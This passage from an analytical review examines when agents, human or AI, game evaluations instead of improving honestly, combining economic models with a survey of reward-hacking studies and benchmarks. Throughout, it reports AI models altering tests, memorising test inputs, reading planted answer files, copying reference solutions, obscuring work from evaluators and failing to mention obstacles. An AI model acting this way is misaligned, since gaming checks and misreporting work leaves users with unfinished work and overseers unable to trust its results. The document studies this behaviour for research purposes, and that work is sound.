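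Agarwal and colleagues let Ω change over time but don't tie it to capability. They also point out that the mixed equilibrium isn't generally stable, so models in training may not settle there. Still, the example has a sharp switch that would be hard to predict from the solver's behavior alone, and the warning sign would be the growing need for audits.

### One threshold, several or none

Even an agent with a reason to obscure doesn't necessarily have a single capability threshold. In the repaired example, obscuring is worthwhile whenever it takes less than 2/11 (about 18%) of the budget, so whether there is a single threshold depends on how the required effort changes with capability.

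| Effort needed to obscure the second quality | Budgets at which the agent obscures it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 5.5 |
| 10% of B | All |
| 20% of B | None |
| 0.5 + B²/100 | Between about 3.4 and 14.8 |

In the middle two rows, capability makes no difference because a more capable agent also has to fool a proportionally more capable evaluator. In the last row, the evaluator is easy to confuse at first but improves faster than the agent, so the agent eventually goes back to honest work.

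Wang and Huang's own argument compares marginal values, and it needs two conditions at high capability. Productive work must become nearly worthless at the margin, which diminishing returns don't guarantee. If effort e produces e + √e, each unit adds less than the one before but always more than 1. The marginal benefit of degrading the evaluation must also not shrink too quickly as the budget grows. If one more unit of productive work is worth 1/√B and one more unit of degrading is worth 1/B, productive work is worth more at every budget above 1. Degrading would eventually be worth more if the marginal value of productive work approached zero while that of degrading stayed above some positive number. For B* to be the only threshold, the difference between the two values must also change sign only once.

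*Performance Manipulation* (2026) derives a capability threshold from different assumptions, using a model of a contest whose participants use AI. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which benefits people of high ability more, and mechanical work, which AI makes easy for almost everyone. When the AI's capability is modest, the abler contestants' advantage in creative work lets the organizer tell them apart from the rest. The threshold concerns the AI's capability, not the contestants', and it arises because AI eases mechanical work more than creative work, even if nobody degrades the evaluation.

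### When better verification can replace a better model

An evaluator worried about such thresholds could invest in checking the work or buy a more capable agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compares these options for personal AI agents that work for the same user over a long time. The user can assign a task to a small model and reward high effort, or to a large model that makes only a low effort. The reward might be a larger computation budget for future tasks.

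High effort raises the small model's chance of success from p_S to p_S + Δ and costs the agent c. The user pays a bonus only for verified success. If verification has strength s, between 0 and 1, the smallest bonus that makes high effort worthwhile is c/(sΔ). Weaker verification requires a larger bonus, but the agent collects it less often, so the average payment stays the same. Verification matters because Su assumes the user never promises a bonus larger than v, the value of the task.

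Let k_S and k_L be the costs of running the two models, and p_L the large model's chance of success. If p_S + Δ is greater than p_L, Su's Theorem 2 states that the small model with a bonus is the better choice when v is at least the larger of

- c/(sΔ), and
- [k_S − k_L + (c/Δ)(p_S + Δ)] / (p_S + Δ − p_L).

Otherwise, the large model is better for every task.

Suppose the small model costs 1 to run and succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% with effort that costs 0.6. The large model costs 2 to run and succeeds 70% of the time. The small model is then the better choice for tasks worth at least 2/s or 6, whichever is larger.

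| Verification strength s | Smallest bonus that works | Task value above which the small model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 |

Better verification can thus make up for a less capable model, but raising s above a third makes no further difference here. If the large model improves from 70% to 75%, the second threshold rises from 6 to 12, and at 80% no amount of verification makes the small model worth choosing. In Su's simulations, the threshold fell from about 17 to 4 as tasks became easier to verify.

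Some of Su's practical advice conflicts with the theorem. Su warns teams against buying capability if they can't verify results, but by the inequality, the large model is the better choice exactly when verification is weak, because it needs no bonus. A corollary also gets the effect of price backward. If the large model becomes more expensive, the small one also becomes worthwhile for less valuable tasks.

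Su treats the strength of verification as given, so the agent can't weaken it, and nothing in the theorem links it to capability. Wang and Huang's assumption that capable agents are harder to evaluate would link the two. In the example, for a task worth 10, the user can offer a large enough bonus only if s is at least 0.2. If s falls from 0.21 to 0.19 as agents produce more complicated work, the user can no longer offer that bonus, and the small model's effort drops from high to low. This would be a sharp threshold even though the agent never tries to make its work harder to check.

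## What has been measured in people and in AI models

Averages over many students can hide sharp switches by individuals, but the explanations for a shift to gaming predict different behavior in individual agents.

| What to look for | Linear costs | Rising marginal costs | One-off cost of gaming | Noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's ability rises steadily | Gaming share jumps | Gaming share changes continuously | Gaming share jumps between zero and a mix, and changes gradually on one side | The agent games on a gradually changing fraction of attempts |
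| The agent repeats the same task | One method, the same every time | Some of each method every time | Only honest work every time, or some of each every time | Sometimes one method, sometimes the other |
| Ability or incentives return to their old level | Gaming share jumps back at the same point | Gaming share returns the way it came | Gaming may continue | The fraction returns the way it came |

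If a task has no honest solution, no amount of effort will produce real improvement, so an agent can only game the task or give up. How often agents game such a task depends on how hard gaming is and how willing they are to do it. We therefore can't use that rate to tell whether gaming starts to take less effort than real improvement as ability rises.

Most AI studies count the attempts that involve any gaming, usually called *reward hacking* in machine learning, rather than measuring the gaming share. The two measures can differ a lot. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents on several kinds of task together, describes an early training run in which models copied from reference solutions they could access. On one set of tasks, they copied in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The 43% figure is closer to the gaming share, because attempts that earn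 no reward add nothing to the score.

### Students

Students with higher intelligence scores and better grades generally commit less academic misconduct, such as cheating, plagiarism and skipping classes. This seems to conflict with the reports of cheating by students with high grades that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compare with their model.

Cheating can fall with ability on average and still be more common among the strongest students than among those in the middle. This would happen if, for example, 30% of the weakest third of students cheated, 10% of the middle third and 20% of the strongest third. Many of the strongest students might be just short of the grade they need for a selective university, which is where Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model predicts cheating.

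The general trend fits a bias toward improvement, with m larger than n. It also fits a pass mark with a fixed set-up effort, where only weaker students cheat even if ability is biased toward gaming. Causation may also run the other way, since students who cheat or skip classes learn less. Conscientious students may both study more and cheat less, regardless of the effort each takes. Comparing different students at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

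### Learning agents with flawed rewards

Ability is easier to vary in AI models than in people, because researchers can train agents of different sizes on the same task. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They trained each agent on a proxy reward and then measured its performance on the true reward. They tested nine proxies in four simulated settings and varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

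| Setting | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Behavior changed abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrictions during the COVID pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the traffic cases, cars join a highway from a side road. The true aim is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they control merge, which slightly slows the cars behind it. Larger networks stop the car before it merges, so the many cars on the highway keep their speed while the stopped car makes no progress. This raises the average speed but also lengthens the average commute.

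In the insulin case, behavior changed gradually. Larger networks gave the patient more insulin, which lowered the health risk measured by the proxy reward but raised the total cost of treatment, the true measure in this case. The change may have been gradual partly because a dose can rise little by little, whereas a car either merges or doesn't, just as the student must either write an essay or buy one. That can't fully explain the difference, because the COVID agents also changed abruptly, even though their change was to impose restrictions earlier, which is a matter of degree.

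Pan and colleagues also measured ability in three other ways: longer training, more precise control of a car and better information about infections. All three tended to lower the true reward, though better information did so only slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

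This experiment isolates the effect of ability better than most later ones. The proxy stayed the same as the networks grew, nobody trained the agents against gaming, and such simple networks couldn't recognize a test. But each network learned separately, so the jumps are differences between agents rather than changes within one. They also occurred under a fixed evaluation, so they don't support Wang and Huang's conjecture about agents that make their work harder to evaluate.

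The jumps came with little warning. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problems by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they reported on in detail did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one of the five cases they tested.

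### Larger and stronger language models

A more recent paper, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), found a similar effect of size in language models trained on a flawed reward that they could earn by gaming. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up gaming 8% of the time. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, including Qwen2.5, did so 45% to 50% of the time. The paper calls this pattern "threshold-like".

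The same numbers fit a gradual change. In the curvature formula, the ratio of gaming to improvement rises as a constant power of ability. If we measure ability by model size and assume the ratio of gamed to honest attempts follows the same rule, a power of about 1.5 fits both Qwen2.5 models. On that curve, gaming rises from 10% to 90% of attempts over a 19-fold increase in size. We would need results for many sizes in between to distinguish this from a jump. The comparison within the Qwen2.5 family comes close to isolating the effect of size, since the training environment was the same.

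Stronger models appear to game less in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 programming tasks that range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. *SpecBench* gives the agent tests that check each feature separately and withholds tests that check whether the features work together. It measures gaming as the gap between the two pass rates. The gap is smaller for models that score higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile across runs rises by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

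A gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't have to come from gaming. Every model passes nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that it fails. A weak model that tries honestly but can't make the features work together gets the same gap as a model that games. Some gaming was unmistakable, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But a smaller gap in stronger models mainly means that they write better programs. The gap would shrink even if they gamed just as often when they had the chance.

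*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses logs of each agent's actions to measure gaming separately from success. The tasks have honest solutions but also offer shortcuts, such as skipping required steps or using answers from files that aren't part of the task. The table gives results for nine of the 13 models, including on harder versions of the tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Gaming rate, standard tasks | Gaming rate, harder tasks |
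|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

A model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it games tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeed about 88% of the time, but Opus 4.5 never games the standard tasks, while o3 does so in 12% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and gaming is only about 0.26.

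Training seems to matter more than ability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero, whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, games evaluations over 20 times as often as V3. R1-Zero is also slightly more successful, so the comparison doesn't hold ability constant. Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence about the later training as a whole, not about reinforcement learning alone.

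*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares gaming by versions of a 20-billion-parameter model before and after training on programming tasks that rewarded gaming. Because the versions are all the same size, size can't explain a change in gaming after that training. Some versions had first received training meant to give them a good character, but this didn't prevent gaming.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models in simple grid-based environments, concludes that gaming is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models", not a product of specific training choices. That may be right about why gaming is advantageous, but the DeepSeek results suggest that training choices have a large effect on how often a model games the evaluation.

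### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. Models were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass only by gaming the tests. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of a single test, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The benchmark used 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained problems, each in both versions.

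On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5 gamed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally gamed more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The results for GPT-5 alone vary almost as much as they possibly could.

| Tasks given to GPT-5 | Conditions | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
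| Software projects, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Software projects, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Software projects, conflicting | Strict instructions and an option to stop and ask for help | 9% |
| Self-contained, conflicting | Loose instructions | 92% |
| Self-contained, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Self-contained, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |

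The model is the same throughout, so ability can't explain the differences. On the self-contained problems, the instructions alone changed the rate from 92% to 1%. The option to stop also reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The higher rates among more capable models suggest that ability makes gaming easier (n is positive). They can't show that n is larger than m, because these tasks can't be done honestly at any level of ability. The models also differ in their training, so differences in willingness to game may explain part of the pattern. In some cases, a model may not have been gaming. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified following a wrong test as a way to keep old software working, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

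The models gamed the evaluation more when the original task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need time to understand a complicated program even if it is only gaming the evaluation. This is more evidence that skill at a task helps in faking it.

### Successive generations from one laboratory

AI companies publish their own test results when they release a model, and OpenAI's results show both rises and falls during 2026. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the model's safety, that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks.

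*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its next-generation model, describes a related test with difficult or impossible tasks that tempt a model to act outside its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported another mixed result. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's programming agent substantially reduced these omissions.

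Going beyond one's authority isn't always gaming, but failing to mention an obstacle can make unfinished work look finished. None of these comparisons isolates ability, because each generation brings new training as well as more skill. OpenAI also designed the GPT-6 Astra test in response to an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The fall from 48% to zero could reflect training against this kind of behavior. A more capable model may also solve more of the difficult tasks honestly, or be better at recognizing a test. Still, the fall shows that gaming doesn't have to increase from one generation to the next.

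### When honest work or gaming gets harder

Researchers can also keep the model fixed, rather than compare models, and vary how much effort honest work or gaming takes. In Thaman's harder tasks, the shortcuts stayed the same, but the typical honest solution took 23 tool uses, such as running a command, up from 12. All 13 models gamed the harder tasks more.

The increase is close to what a gradual mix predicts. If tool use is a fair measure of effort, honest work came to require about 1.9 times as much effort. With k = 2, or with percentage errors and a noise level of 1, the ratio of gamed to ungamed attempts should then rise 1.9-fold. Among the seven models that already gamed more than 3% of the time, this ratio rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. Among the four with rates between 0.6% and 0.9%, it rose by a factor of 4.6 to 6.7, so their behavior was more sensitive to the effort required.

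These rates are averages over many tasks, so the models may still have switched abruptly on individual tasks. Thaman infers a "complexity threshold" below which training suppresses gaming in the most honest models. But two levels of difficulty aren't enough to locate a threshold, and the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be statistically significant on their own.

Thaman found that when tasks formed a chain, gaming rose sharply once the chain reached five steps, then leveled off or fell slightly. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself, so the jump comes from a change in the task while the model's ability stays the same.

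Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, separately varied how hard it was to solve a puzzle and how hard it was to cheat. They gave five models puzzles with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. The models generally cheated more when the puzzles were made harder, for example by allowing two guesses instead of six in the word game Wordle. They cheated less when the answer file was made harder to find.

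For two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, gaming fell from 100% to zero in a single step. The instructions told the model where the answer was at the easiest level, but the model had to search for it at the next. The drop looks like the sharp switch, but the step was large. A model that reads a file when told where it is may not search for one, even if searching takes very little effort.

Roth and colleagues also tried raising the stakes by telling AI models they would be rewarded for winning, or replaced by another model if they lost. This made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models gamed slightly less. Higher stakes don't change the gaming share in the curvature model either, but they can make gaming worthwhile in the model with a set-up cost. However, telling an AI model about a reward may not affect it the way a real reward affects a person.

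*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar effect of difficulty in programming. Models rarely tried to game easy problems, and more models tended to try as the problems got harder. Some models recognized that they were in a test environment and gamed it anyway. Recognizing a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, so the effect of this recognition is hard to correct for.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models learned to game during training. Among answers that passed the visible tests, gaming was less common on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one. On the difficult set, no model gamed in more than 14% of its passing answers. The paper's explanation is that gaming is also harder to carry out on difficult problems.

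These findings are compatible because gaming depends on how hard it is relative to honest work. Thaman and Roth and colleagues made honest work harder and left gaming as easy as before. In *Countdown-Code* and on the impossible tasks, difficulty also made gaming harder. More gaming on harder tasks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of greater ability, which may make both gaming and honest work easier.

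Evaluators can use the same principle. Thaman made gaming harder by restricting access to files and checking each step more strictly. Across all models and tasks, gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### Changes within a single model

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed two small language models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, while they learned to solve programming problems. The models could earn the full reward by writing a correct program or by altering the tests that graded it. Each went through the same three phases, and the pattern held when Wu and Tang repeated the training with five different random starting points:

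- In roughly the first 10 training steps, the model often altered the tests, but its programs usually failed the altered tests too.
- Until about step 25, it mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, it went back to altering the tests, now successfully, and soon did little else.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to gaming because honest work earned them so little. To test this, they switched to easier problems. The larger model kept solving problems honestly, but the smaller one, which solved fewer, still returned to gaming. They also limited how many correct programs could count toward learning at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to gaming.

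This is a rapid change within one agent, and the experiment with limits shows that incentives affect its timing. But the change happened during training, which does more than raise ability. Training also makes recently rewarded behavior more frequent, so a model that happens to find a successful way to game will soon use it more. The speed of the change therefore depends partly on how fast the model learns, which comparative statics leaves out.

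In this experiment, a program that failed any test also got no reward for the tests it passed, so there was little reason to mix the two methods on one problem. Rewarding each test passed would give a better idea of whether a model prefers to mix them.

Roth and colleagues tested whether looking up answers persists across games. Three models played Wordle in sequences of ten games and could remember the earlier games in the sequence. They often played several games before first looking up an answer, but once a model had done so, it almost always did it again.

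We would expect this if finding the file takes effort only once, as with the student who keeps using an old answer key, but it doesn't prove that explanation. If a model were more inclined to game in some sequences than in others, gaming in one game would predict gaming in the next even if the first had no lasting effect. A language model may also repeat what it did before because its earlier actions are part of the text it is continuing. A better test would make the game easy again after the first look-up and compare the model with one that had played only easy games.

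### Switching at a predicted point

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, calculated in advance where a model's behavior should switch. The choice was between two kinds of effort, one selfish and one cooperative, so the experiment isn't directly about gaming. A model could answer a simple question for a private reward of 0.35, or pay a cost k to learn a fact that would save another agent from an unsafe choice. If it paid, the team succeeded and the model received a share α of a reward of 1. Paying is then in the model's own interest when

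α > 0.35 + k.

If k is 0.10, for example, the model should start paying when its share passes 0.45. Malenfant tested nine values of k and many shares, with 3,015 decisions for each model. Three of the five models started to pay most of the time at a share close to the predicted one, with an average error between 0.013 and 0.030. The table shows how often they paid at the predicted share and at 0.05 below and above it.

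| Model | Just below | At the predicted value | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | over 99% |

This closely resembles the sharp switch that linear costs produce, including in the middle column, where both choices have the same payoff. The choices also show very little noise. In the logit formula, λ would have to be below 0.01 for Nemotron-3 Ultra to pay 404 times out of 405 when paying is better by only 0.05.

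The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every share and cost, so they had no switching point to compare. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where paying left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it gave priority to protecting the other agent. Claude Opus 4.8 switched sharply near the predicted value, but it also paid in 46% of all cases where paying left it worse off. Since it paid only 15% of the time just below the predicted value, it must have paid more often at some shares further below.

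Malenfant varied the incentives, not the models' ability, and stated the payoffs explicitly. Each decision was between two options, so a model could not mix them. In the full game, where the models had to both decide whether to buy the information and act on it, some of the same models changed more gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 bought the information every time when it was free, 46% of the time at a cost of 0.30, and 13% of the time at 0.40.

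One part of the study does involve gaming. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores in the full game. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team's success rate from 22% to 100%, but went from buying the information 51% of the time to almost never buying it. The model didn't need the information because the instructions exploited the fact that the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

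The model did not change, so the switch came from optimizing its instructions for the score, not from greater ability. Malenfant then designed another method that credits buying information only when the information changes the outcome. Models given instructions from this method kept buying information whether the pattern was present, absent or reversed.
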